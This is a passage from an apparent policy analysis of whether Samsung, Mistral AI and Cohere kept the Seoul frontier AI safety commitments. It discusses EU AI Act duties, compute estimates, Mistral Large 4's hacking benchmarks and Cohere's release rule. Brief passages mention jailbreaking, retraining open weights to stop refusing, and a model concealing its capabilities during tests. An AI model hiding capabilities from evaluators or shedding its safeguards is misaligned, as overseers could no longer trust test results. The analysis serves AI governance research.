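Samsung's framework fits the first part of the pledge well because it is an internal policy for finding risks, testing models and correcting faults. The pledge does not require thresholds or a readiness to stop, so there would be little to criticise if Samsung had signed only the pledge.

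However, the requirement to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit comes from the Seoul commitments, and the pledge contains no such requirement. Samsung's document has the title and timing that the commitments called for, but Samsung credits it to the pledge. The pledge also refers to the commitments by name, and its signatories undertake to develop AI responsibly in line with them, so keeping the pledge cannot release Samsung from the stricter commitments.

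The simplest explanation is that whoever wrote the ethics page may have confused the two promises, which have similar names, date from the same week and overlap on risk management. News coverage at the time also linked them closely. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* described the pledge as aligned with the commitments. It also quoted Samsung's executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, who told the summit that minimising misuse and maximising benefits "must be a global conversation". He spoke of the summit's three themes of safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The article does not mention a framework from Samsung.

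A less innocent possibility is that Samsung compared its document with both promises and chose the one it had kept. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct. Samsung does not appear to have disputed the British list or withdrawn its signature. Of the eight companies that signed both promises, all but Samsung and IBM published frameworks for severe risks.

### Whether Samsung has a frontier model to govern

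Samsung's best defence is that it makes phones, televisions and appliances, and that its AI models are too small to pose severe risks. The Seoul text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Samsung would learn little from running a bioweapons knowledge test on a model that summarises text messages. But toxic or false output could affect many of its customers every day, so a safety team with limited time might reasonably address it first.

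The known facts about Samsung's own Gauss models mostly support this. Samsung introduced Gauss 2 in several sizes in November 2024 and planned to build it into products. A year later, *Samsung develops its own Agentic AI tools and improves Gauss AI models* (Shaik, 2025) described newer versions that employees used to search internal documents and build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

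The latest evidence is a hidden menu in the code of a test version of Samsung's phone software. TecStudio's *One UI 9.5 revela pistas de um modelo Gauss 4* (2026) reports that the menu lists several models Samsung has not announced. If their labels follow the usual conventions, the smallest has about 2 billion effective parameters and the largest 30 billion. The menu also offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, probably so that Samsung's engineers can compare them with their own.

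The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter and token shows how far a 30-billion-parameter model is likely to be from the frontier. To reach the European Union's level of 10²⁵ training operations, it would need this many tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 30 × 10⁹) ≈ 5.6 × 10¹³

That is 56 trillion tokens, about three times as many as TII used for its largest Falcon-H1 model. Samsung has not disclosed how much data it uses, but a model of this size is very unlikely to reach the much higher threshold in South Korea's AI Basic Act. The law therefore gives Samsung little reason to add severe risks to its framework.

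The defence is weaker for AI that runs on Samsung's servers. The framework is about "on-device AI", but some of the more capable features on Samsung phones, including writing help and generative photo editing, send data to the company's servers. In *Samsung is working on a private cloud for Galaxy AI*, Siddiqui (2026) found signs of a new server system in the same test software. Its code refers to open models from Google and Alibaba, which Samsung could run itself. Google has published a safety framework, but Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so Samsung could not assume that Alibaba had tested its model against thresholds for severe risk.

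The planned system could also make misuse harder to trace. In the design Siddiqui describes, Samsung would see a request but not who sent it. This would protect privacy, and Samsung could still filter individual requests. However, it would find it harder to notice if one person spread a dangerous project over fifty harmless-looking questions. Samsung has not announced the system and may change it, but a framework for severe risks would be the natural place to explain how it weighs privacy against monitoring.

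Samsung's decision to sign is the larger problem for the defence. When it signed in May 2024, the company already made phones and appliances, and its models were already behind the leaders. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Kakao and KT also develop AI in South Korea, but they signed only the Business Pledge. It is unclear whether all four could have signed the stricter text, but they show that a Korean company could support the summit without promising a framework for severe risks. Samsung may have signed partly out of courtesy to the host government, on which its chip business depends. If so, state backing helped secure the signature but did nothing to make Samsung carry out the commitment.

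Samsung could still keep the promise with little effort by adding a page to state that none of its models is at the frontier and to specify when it would begin testing for severe risks. It could apply the same rule to large models it takes from other developers. Samsung does not appear to have made such a statement or to have publicly cited its models' small size as a defence.

As of early December 2026, Samsung was not known to have revised the framework. Its ethics page, updated in June, still presents the framework as fulfilling the pledge. Meanwhile, a Samsung editorial describes AI as entering "an agentic age", in which it acts for people but leaves the final decision to them. The 2025 framework does not mention agents, and its benchmarks for toxicity, bias and truthfulness measure what a model writes, not what it does with access to someone's phone.

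Samsung has also gained a stake in a developer with larger ambitions, the French company Mistral AI. In September 2026 Samsung (2026) announced that it had led a funding round for Mistral AI and would adapt its models for Samsung's chip operations. The two companies presented the deal during a state summit between South Korea and France. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a framework for severe risks. As a lead investor, Samsung could have asked Mistral AI for one.

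## Mistral AI's missed deadline and its legal duties in Europe

Mistral AI, the French developer in which Samsung invested in September 2026, missed the Seoul deadline and was not known to have published a safety framework by early December 2026. The Technology Innovation Institute has not published one either, but Mistral is subject to European law, which requires developers of sufficiently powerful models to manage severe risks. In October 2026 Mistral released a model that anyone can download and that has strong hacking skills, which makes it much harder to argue that the company's models are too weak to need a framework.

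### Ties to the French state

Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has owned shares in Mistral since the company's first funding round in 2023 and invested again in September 2025. Its stake is probably small, because private companies led the largest rounds. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the 2025 round of €1.7 billion, and Samsung led the next one, worth €3 billion, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026). Bpifrance is also Mistral's partner in a very large AI campus planned near Paris, which they announced in May 2025 with Nvidia and MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 helped to found.

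The French armed forces are a Mistral customer. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its services access to Mistral's models. Arnould (2026), in *Mistral AI au cœur de la défense*, links Mistral's defence work to France's wish to depend less on foreign technology.

Less is known about the value of the company's other public contracts. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (May 2026) identified only one major French contract for Mistral's products with a published price, a framework agreement with Caisse des Dépôts, the public financial institution that co-owns Bpifrance. EDF, the state electricity company, had also signed an agreement but did not disclose the amount. None of these contracts is known to include a condition on severe risks.

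Political sponsorship is Mistral's most visible tie to the French state. President Emmanuel Macron called the company "French genius" in December 2023, according to Contrary Research, an investment research firm. On the eve of the Paris summit, he urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, instead of ChatGPT. By October 2026, FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) was describing the company as Macron's standard-bearer for French innovation. Cédric O, a former digital minister under Macron, was a founding adviser and shareholder.

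The French government has used its influence at least once to push for lighter AI safety rules. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. The three governments preferred codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. Cédric O had campaigned publicly against strict rules. Germany and Italy had their own reasons, so Mistral's interests cannot fully explain the proposal, but France was clearly willing to defend a position that suited the company. The final law included binding rules anyway.

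### The summit in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit, where the frameworks were due, and gave most of the attention to investment, adoption and AI in the public interest. The British summit of 2023 had been about misuse and loss of control. Seven months before the French summit, Pouget (2024) warned in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the momentum from the British meeting would meet an obstacle in France, which still had to work out its alternative.

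Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticises the organisers for moving an international scientific report on AI safety to a side event while company executives took the main stage. It also criticises Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, for dismissing existential risks as "science fiction". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, describes a turn from caution to boosterism. However, CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counted around 100 side events over about ten days, including some on the new dangers of frontier AI.

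On 6 February 2025, the day G42 published its framework, Mistral launched a new version of Le Chat. French Tech Journal's *From Code to Commerce* reports that Mistral announced a series of business deals at the summit, and that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the goal was to be a global market leader. One of the new partners was Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and software.

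In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford welcomed new safety commitments from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, and asked in the heading of the same passage where France's Mistral was. MLex reported that speakers at the summit described the response to earlier international promises as patchy.

France had more influence over Mistral that week than it is likely to have again. It was the host of the Paris summit, a shareholder in Mistral and the company's most vocal promoter, and only days before it had founded INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. There is no public evidence that any French official asked Mistral for the framework. This does not prove that French sponsorship caused Mistral to miss the deadline, since developers without it, such as Inflection AI, also published nothing. But the government had set aside frontier safety, the subject of the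 frameworks, so missing the deadline had very little consequence for Mistral.

Mistral is still not known to have published a safety framework. METR, Stelling and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute all listed it as having none, based on evidence from December 2025 to June 2026. None of the titles on Mistral's blog up to 24 August 2026 announces a framework, although they include two safety tools, a moderation service in November 2024 and a small classifier for harmful content, Shieldstral, in August 2026. Mistral's *Welcome to our Legal Center* gathers the company's key legal documents, and no safety framework is known to be among them. Mistral does not appear to have explained the absence.

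### What European law requires

The AI Act has two levels of duties for developers of general-purpose models. According to CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, developers of models trained with more than 10²³ operations generally have duties on transparency and copyright. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk (harm that could spread on a large scale), so their developers must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

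These duties are broad, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a more detailed Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and a developer may show in some other way that it complies with the law. The Code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. According to a Commission page that the law firm Sidley reproduced, the safety chapter concerns only the few developers whose models pose systemic risk.

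Mistral signed the Code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The article says that only xAI limited its signature to the safety chapter, so Mistral appears to have signed all three chapters.

The safety chapter turns much of the Seoul promise into something a regulator can check. The table compares the two, using the Future of Life Institute's summary of the chapter in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

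| | Seoul commitments | Safety and Security Chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes a framework | Every signatory | Signatories with a systemic-risk model |
| Risks | Severe risks, left undefined | Systemic risks, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | Set by the developer | Set by the developer as measurable tiers with safety margins, including at least one tier its models have not reached |
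| Forecasts | None required | Estimate of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far |
| Rule for stopping | No development or deployment if risks cannot stay below the thresholds | Development and deployment only while risks are acceptable; otherwise restrictions, more safeguards or withdrawal |
| Review | When the approach changes, with public reasons | At least once a year after release, with documented reasons for changes |
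| Readers | The public | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary where this helps to reduce risk |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its completion. The Office can judge the framework more impartially than the French government could under the Seoul text, because it owns no shares in Mistral and does not depend on the company for national prestige.

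However, the public may learn less under the AI Act than under the Seoul commitments. Mistral could legally have a complete framework, send it to EU regulators and publish nothing. The lack of a public document is therefore evidence that Mistral has not kept its Seoul promise, but it is weak evidence of whether the company obeys the AI Act.

### Whether a Mistral model passes the compute test

Mistral gives each of its models a legal label. As of mid-2026, none of the labels for the main models in the table mentioned systemic risk.

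| Model | Release | Mistral's label |
|---|---|---|
| Medium 3.0 | May 2025 | General Purpose AI Model |
| Large 3.0 | December 2025 | General Purpose AI Model |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | General Purpose AI Model |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | General Purpose AI Model |

The labels come from Mistral's pages on the Medium family and Large 3.0, and from its *Leanstral*. They are the company's own classification and do not show that the Commission has checked it. No public classification is known for Mistral Large 4, the company's most powerful model, introduced in October 2026.

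An outsider can estimate the answer. Mistral disclosed that Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. In this kind of design, only the active parameters count towards the computing power. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter and token, the training data needed to reach the legal line is:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 49 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹³

That is 34 trillion tokens, nearly twice what TII used for its largest Falcon-H1 model. If Mistral used 20 trillion, the total would be about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, clearly below the threshold. Mistral has not disclosed how many tokens it used. Even for a much smaller model, Ministral 3 3B, Mistral (2026) gives only a range, above 10 trillion tokens.

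The hardware suggests a higher total. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the same assumption as for Naver's cybersecurity model, the cluster reaches the line in this time:

10²⁵ ÷ (3,800 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds

This is about 30 days, and developers often train a flagship model for longer. The token estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from its results. Mistral spent another three weeks on that stage after the preview. The Commission counts computing power from these later stages, although chips usually work less efficiently during them. Large 4 is therefore more likely than not to have passed 10²⁵ operations, but Mistral could show otherwise by publishing one figure.

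Mistral's older and weaker Large 2 may have reached the threshold, while its successor, Large 3, may not have. Large 2, from July 2024, has 123 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so it would have reached the threshold with less than 14 trillion training tokens. Large 3 has 675 billion parameters but uses only about 41 billion per token, so it would need about 41 trillion training tokens, which makes Mistral's label for it plausible.

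A developer can argue that a model above the computing threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. Releasing a model's weights openly exempts its developer from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

If Large 4 is a systemic-risk model and its preview on 6 October 2026 counts as its launch on the European market, the Code would have required Mistral to complete its framework by 22 September, two weeks earlier, and give the AI Office the full text by 29 September at the latest. Mistral would also have had to give the office a report on the model's risks before the launch. It may have done all of this without telling the public.

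### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, gain access to models, order a recall and impose fines. Models on the market before August 2025, such as Large 2 and Medium 3.0, have until August 2027 to comply.

The clearest evidence of enforcement concerns training data, not severe risks. Every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data. The AI Office is investigating whether developers comply, according to *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. The lab had found 80 summaries by early December 2026 and believed that another 46 models lacked one. It gave the five Mistral summaries it evaluated a C for both transparency and usefulness, roughly the same as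 OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It found no summary for two Mistral coding models, Devstral 2 and Devstral Small, and did not list Large 4.

Mistral's record on these summaries suggests that an enforceable deadline works better than a voluntary one. When Mistral released its third generation of models in December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that neither Mistral nor OpenAI nor Google had published a meaningful summary for its latest models. According to AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B*, Mistral last updated that model's summary on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, though the timing could be a coincidence. The lab found that the summary still lacked a list of the websites Mistral had collected data from. Although the document Mistral produced for the regulator was mediocre, it had produced none for the Seoul summit.

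There is no known public enforcement action against Mistral over severe risks. The AI Office would probably begin by asking for documents in private, so the absence of public action is weak evidence that the office is satisfied.

### Tests by governments and other outsiders

Singapore's AI safety institute led an exercise in which government bodies from the European Union and eight countries, including France and South Korea, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, among them English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. People and AI models judged the answers, and the testers found that a model's safeguards can vary from one language to another.

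This evidence is useful to a company that promotes its models' command of many languages. But the testing was mainly meant to improve test methods, and like the published tests of K2 Think and Falcon-H1R, it examined safeguards rather than dangerous capabilities. Mistral is not known to have explained what it did with the results.

Independent ratings differ. *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, published by MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, rates a November 2024 version of Mistral Large "Very Good" on safety in French. The categories include weapons of mass destruction, but a system can give unsafe answers to up to 15.1% of the prompts on these weapons and still be rated "Very Good". MLCommons also tested the model with a filter on its output, which people who download the weights can leave out.

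Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security tools and so has a commercial interest in finding problems, reported a much harsher result in May 2025. It said that two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which process images as well as text, were 18 to 40 times more likely than leading American models to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The fact that a model answers does not prove that its answers would help anyone build anything. The finding still matters because it is one of the few public tests of a Mistral model on the subject that safety frameworks are meant to cover.

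Mistral's disclosures do little to resolve the difference. The European Open Source AI Index found the weights of Large 3 but no technical paper or information about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* scored the company zero on disclosing which of its products supply the most user data for training. Mistral's documentation page for Large 4 lists features and prices but no safety results.

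### Large 4 and its hacking skills

Mistral introduced Large 4 as a public preview on 6 October 2026 and released the weights around three weeks later, on the date it had promised. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) described the release as giving companies more control over their cybersecurity. The main results come from Mistral's own announcements.

| Test | Result | Comparison or limit |
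|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 exercises from security competitions | Preview solved 93% | One of the highest results for an open model |
| Reproducing a real software flaw, then repairing it | Preview scored 82%, the highest of any model | Some leading closed models scored near zero because they refused |
| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | Final model scored 51% | Two Chinese open models scored 56% and 57% |
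| Refusing malicious cyber requests | Final model refused 96.6% | Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, refused 94% |

The 82% result shows that Large 4, an open model, now has hacking skills that other developers restrict through refusals. It does not show that Large 4 is the best model at hacking, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did not attempt the task. The preview ranked among the top five models in the world on the Cyber Index. At least in this field, that is close enough to the Seoul definition of frontier AI that Mistral has little basis for arguing that the model falls outside it.

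The refusal rate is a good result for ordinary use, but the model did not refuse 3.4% of malicious requests. More importantly, someone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing, as with TII's Falcon. Mistral's *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids weapons development and military activities on the company's own platform. It does not apply to open models or to products that customers run on their own servers, so the armed forces can use Mistral's technology on their own systems without breaking the company's rules.

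Before releasing the weights, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities a version with fewer restrictions and stronger cyber capabilities to red-team. This is the right kind of access because it lets testers see what the model can do once its safeguards are removed. No other state-backed signatory is known to have given government testers such access before an open release. The authorities' names and findings are not known to be public.

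The schedule weakened the red-teaming. Mistral announced the testing and an end-of-month release of the weights on the same day, so it had set the date before the testers could report. A serious finding might still have delayed the release, but Mistral had not said how serious it would have to be. The company also kept training the model in the meantime. It credits three more weeks of reinforcement learning with "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity, so early testers did not examine the model that the public received.

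Under G42's framework, a score of 93% on Cybench would very probably have led to in-depth tests, and a model that proved able to automate powerful attacks could not have been released openly. Mistral may have concluded that Large 4 cannot automate such attacks, or that the benefits outweigh the danger. It has published neither a threshold nor its reasoning, and there are no known tests of Large 4 for help with biological weapons or for loss of control.

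### Mistral's position and its critics

Mistral argues that restrictions on models can themselves be dangerous. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can repair it, and the filters of closed models may block that work. A hospital or power company could also lose access to a foreign provider's model during an attack. Attackers, meanwhile, find ways around the filters. Mistral concludes that defenders should be able to run a capable model on their own machines under their own rules. Its usage policy similarly says that technology should be "as neutral as possible" and that users should choose their own controls. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

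This argument has some force for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders use the same skills and comparable Chinese models are already free to download. Large 4 therefore probably helps attackers less than its scores suggest. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A hospital can't make its patients immune to a pathogen as quickly as it can patch its software, so giving everyone the same knowledge would favour the attacker.

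Mensch has been sceptical of the larger fears about AI. In 2023 he argued that the law should regulate AI products, not the underlying models. In 2024 he told the New York Times that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence and compared talk of it to belief in God. A company with that view would see little value in thresholds for loss of control, although Mistral signed a text that requires thresholds for severe risks.

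In its white paper on European AI, Mistral calls for simpler regulation "without sacrificing values" and describes its own struggle with bureaucracy as a start-up in an expensive and fast-moving industry. In July 2025 Mensch joined the heads of other large European companies in asking the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. Mistral still signed the Code of Practice soon afterwards.

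The burden was a reasonable concern when Mistral had a few dozen employees, and a full programme of laboratory trials would still be expensive for it. Writing down thresholds would cost much less. Naver did so in less than four weeks, and the Code lets small and medium-sized companies ask the AI Office for assistance. Mistral can afford this work, since it has just raised €3 billion and trains models on its own cluster of 3,800 chips.

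Critics in the safety community object more to Mistral's closeness to the government than to its size. Transformer cites O's role as an example of the ties between state and industry at the Paris summit, and blames those ties for the summit's lack of substance. That may overstate O's influence, since France had its own reasons to want investment and independence from American technology. But these aims led the government to a position that also suited Mistral commercially. The pressure to write a framework now comes from the EU, where France is one of 27 member states.

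## Cohere's framework and Canadian public support

Unlike Mistral AI, Cohere published a framework, in which it explained why it would not set thresholds for severe risks. Cohere (2025) announced the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. The framework covers harms that business customers already face, such as biased summaries of job applications. SaferAI graded it lowest of the twelve frameworks it assessed. In October 2026 the Canadian government agreed to buy a stake in Cohere. One of the published conditions of the deal concerns safety but does not require tests for severe risks.

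### Canada's money and its conditions

Canada first supported Cohere in December 2024, when the federal government announced up to C$240 million to help the company pay for computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre. In August 2025 the government signed an agreement with Cohere to explore uses of AI in the public service. Neither the funding nor the agreement is known to have included a condition on severe risks.

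The federally owned Business Development Bank of Canada became a shareholder in Cohere the following month. The bank and another new investor together committed $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). The fund that invests federal employees' pensions already held shares. The government also supports the company through contracts. Canada's digital minister, Evan Solomon, said "We take care of our champions", according to heise online's *AI Collaboration*.

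The largest commitment came on 29 October 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced an investment of up to C$1.6 billion (about $1.1 billion). *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the wider funding round aims to raise C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. If the round reaches its target and Canada invests the full amount, the new federal stake will be about 4.5% (1.6 ÷ 35.7).

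The conditions in the table come from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

| Subject | What Cohere must do |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada by 2030 |
| Computing power | Commit at least C$1.7 billion to more infrastructure in Canada by 2030 |
| Location | Remain incorporated and headquartered in Canada |
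| Research and training | Invest in research partnerships and create opportunities for students and recent graduates |
| Safety | Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute on safe development and use of advanced AI |

Canada is the only home government known to have attached a safety condition to money for one of the six state-backed signatories. The condition is weak because it only requires Cohere to continue its existing work with the institute. The published terms do not require Cohere to give the institute models before release, set thresholds or publish results. The government will pay in stages and receive regular progress reports, so it could press for more before a later payment. The full contract may also contain stricter terms.

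Canada also has a reason not to press very hard. McLauchlan (2026), in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*, reports that Carney said the investment was on a "commercial basis". In the official announcement, Carney argued that "the bigger and faster" Cohere can grow, the more control businesses and governments will have over their data. A shareholder that wants rapid growth would lose money if Cohere held back a model.

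### A second home government

Cohere is also gaining close ties to Germany. In April 2026 it announced plans to merge with the German AI developer Aleph Alpha at an event in Berlin attended by the digital ministers of Canada and Germany. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* reports that the German government was set to become a major customer and that Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90% of the combined company. Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, committed €500 million in financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026). Schwarz Group later led the October funding round.

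The two companies signed the merger agreement in September, and the deal was in its final steps in late October. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the combined company will keep the name Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Cohere could therefore have two home governments under the Seoul text, and each could leave the questions about thresholds to the other.

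Cohere (2026) promised "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" in the press release on the agreement. Sovereignty here concerns who controls the company, its technology and its customers' data, not whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Cohere has weaker ties to two other governments. Prosperity7, an investment fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, invested again in the October round. Second Front (2026) announced in May that Cohere had received a high-level security authorisation that lets US federal agencies use its models. Neither government is known to have set a condition on severe risks.

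### What the framework covers

Cohere (2025) wrote its 19-page framework for businesses that use its models for work such as analysing contracts or answering customers' questions. It divides the risks from its models into malicious use, such as cybercrime, and harmful output in ordinary use. It also considers attacks on the models themselves, including theft and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data.

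Cohere judges each harm by its likelihood and severity in a business setting, and gives four examples.

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising job applications for a hiring manager | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing software for a company that holds private data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | A user asks a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
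| Malware | A user asks for code to commit a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere considers the two malicious uses unlikely because it expects employers to control what staff do with company software. It acknowledges that the same model would have a different risk profile in a public chatbot. The assumption also fails when Cohere releases model weights for researchers to download, as it did with Command R+ in 2024. That model's licence forbids commercial use, but no employer supervises the people who download it.

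Cohere's safeguards are strongest on security. It limits access to unreleased weights, monitors its systems for intrusions and pays outsiders to report flaws. Customers can choose a "contextual" safety mode, which would let a journalist ask about violent historical events, or a "strict" mode, which prohibits violence, explicit content and profanity. Cohere also tries to reduce unnecessary refusals, partly because they can be discriminatory, for example if a model refuses more often to summarise job applications that are not in English.

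When Cohere can see how people use a model, it watches for abuse and closes accounts. Customers who run a model on their own servers must monitor it themselves. Cohere offers this option because banks and governments want to keep their data private, but as a result it may never learn about misuse.

### The rule for releasing a model

Cohere's chief scientist has the final say on whether a model is safe enough to release, based on a final round of tests by the part of the company that builds the models. Before major releases, an independent firm also tries to break into the software packages that contain the models.

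Cohere considers a model ready when tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, which it calls its "bright line". One strength of this rule is that it applies to small models as well as large ones. Another is that it can delay a release, because Cohere promises to investigate and fix any regression first. Cohere also reports that red-teamers found a model could stop following safety instructions when someone reworded them, and that it turned those attacks into a test for later versions.

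However, the rule compares a model only with its predecessors, not with a fixed level of danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that Cohere is about to replace one model with another.

1. The old model refuses 95% of harmful requests. In a separate hacking test, it can exploit 10% of the software flaws.
2. The new model also refuses 95% of harmful requests, but it can exploit 60% of the flaws.
3. Cohere finds no regression in refusals. If it runs the hacking test at all, the higher score looks like better performance.
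4. The new model passes, although anyone who gets past its refusals now has a hacking tool that works on six times as many flaws.

Standards could also decline gradually, because Cohere does not define "significant". If it accepted a drop of one percentage point in the refusal rate with each release, the rate could fall from 95% to 85% over ten releases, unless Cohere also compared each model with much older ones.

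Cohere's framework has no thresholds for severe risks and no rule for stopping development, so it does not meet paragraphs II and IV of the Seoul commitments. It also has no category for loss of control. The closest entry is "excessive agency", a security term for giving an AI system more freedom to act than its task needs. Cohere lists this as a deployment risk but sets no specific test or limit for it.

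### The case for leaving out severe risks

Cohere discusses severe risks for about a page, giving radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy, and self-replication (a model copying itself to other computers) as examples. It agrees that long-term risks deserve attention, but argues that studies of them often lack a clear account of how harm would occur or a developed method for measuring it. It therefore sets these risks aside and bases its release decisions on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

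Cohere's main example is research on biological weapons. Making one takes more than information, so a study that tests only whether a model gives correct answers covers just part of what an attacker would need. Cohere also objects that existing research does not systematically compare models with other sources, such as the internet. A model that repeats what anyone can find with a search engine may add very little danger.

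These are good objections to a badly designed threshold. If a test cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, a precise pass mark gives false confidence. Staff time is also limited, and there is much better evidence for discrimination in hiring than for AI-assisted nuclear terrorism. A company that sells to banks can reasonably spend most of its effort on hiring discrimination.

The counterargument is that a safety framework is supposed to prepare a developer before the evidence is complete. Stelling and colleagues contrast AI with older high-risk industries, which improved their safety practices gradually after accidents. They argue that this may not work for advanced AI because some harms could be global or irreversible, and dangerous capabilities could appear before safeguards exist. A model might also conceal its capabilities during tests, and competition may push developers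 to put speed first. A developer that waits until a risk is observable in Cohere's sense may therefore write its rules too late.

A developer can also set a threshold without believing that the danger is near, because a threshold is a conditional promise. Cohere could have promised to restrict any model that gave novices substantially more help with a biological weapon than the internet does. If no model ever did, the promise would have required little beyond testing. Other developers already have methods that address both of Cohere's objections. Anthropic uses 2023 online resources as a baseline, and G42's optional laboratory trials measure practical skill as well as knowledge.

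Cohere's treatment of severe risks is also hard to reconcile with its own table of harms. The table includes malware and child sexual abuse material, despite their low likelihood, because the harm would be so serious. The same reasoning would put biological weapons in the table. Cohere's objections justify making thresholds for severe risks modest and provisional, but not omitting them, especially after it had signed a text that requires them.

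### A position older than the public money

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, took a similar view before Canada's large investments. Fortune (2023) reported in June that he considered fears of human extinction overblown and a distraction from "real risks with this technology".

The commitments that Gomez endorsed in the UK government's May 2024 press release concerned severe risks, but in his statement he welcomed the growing attention to misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight. He also wrote that it was essential to "consider all possible risks", while giving priority to those most likely to cause problems. The framework that Cohere later published follows these priorities closely.

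Gomez has not changed his emphasis much since. In September 2026, he challenged doomsday predictions at a Montreal conference, according to Kervin's *AI companies need to show their work* (2026). The same week, The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026) reported his view that a small group of Silicon Valley companies should not be left in charge of AI safety. This concern is reasonable, but it also applies to Cohere, whose chief scientist decides whether its models are safe. Since Gomez's views predate the federal computing money, public support probably did not cause Cohere to leave out severe risks.

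### Why SaferAI gave Cohere 8%

Cohere's overall score from SaferAI was 8%, two percentage points below Naver's. It did best on risk treatment, where its security measures count.

| Dimension | Cohere | Median | Cohere's place among the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | Joint last with Naver and Microsoft |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | Last |
| Risk treatment | 12% | 21% | Ninth |
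| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | Last |

The method penalises a developer several times if it chooses not to cover a category of risk. Cohere loses points for not covering nuclear weapons, for having no threshold for them, and for not specifying safeguards at that threshold. It earns little for its work on biased hiring summaries. Cohere also scored no more than 10% for explaining which risks it left out, which seems harsh because it gave an explicit reason and most developers gave none.

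But scope explains only part of the low score. Naver's 2024 framework covered loss of control and biological weapons, yet scored only 10%. If Cohere had matched the median on risk analysis and scored the same on everything else, its overall score would have risen to about 11%. Cohere also scored low on governance, even though a company can describe audits and independent oversight whatever its view of nuclear risk. The main complaint is still a fair judgement on the Seoul promise.

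METR counts Cohere's document among the twelve published frameworks but lists Samsung's separately, although both concentrate on everyday harms. The distinction is defensible because Cohere at least discusses severe risks and explains why it sets them aside. But it also means that a developer can write very little about severe risks and still be counted as having published a framework.

### Use and revision since 2025

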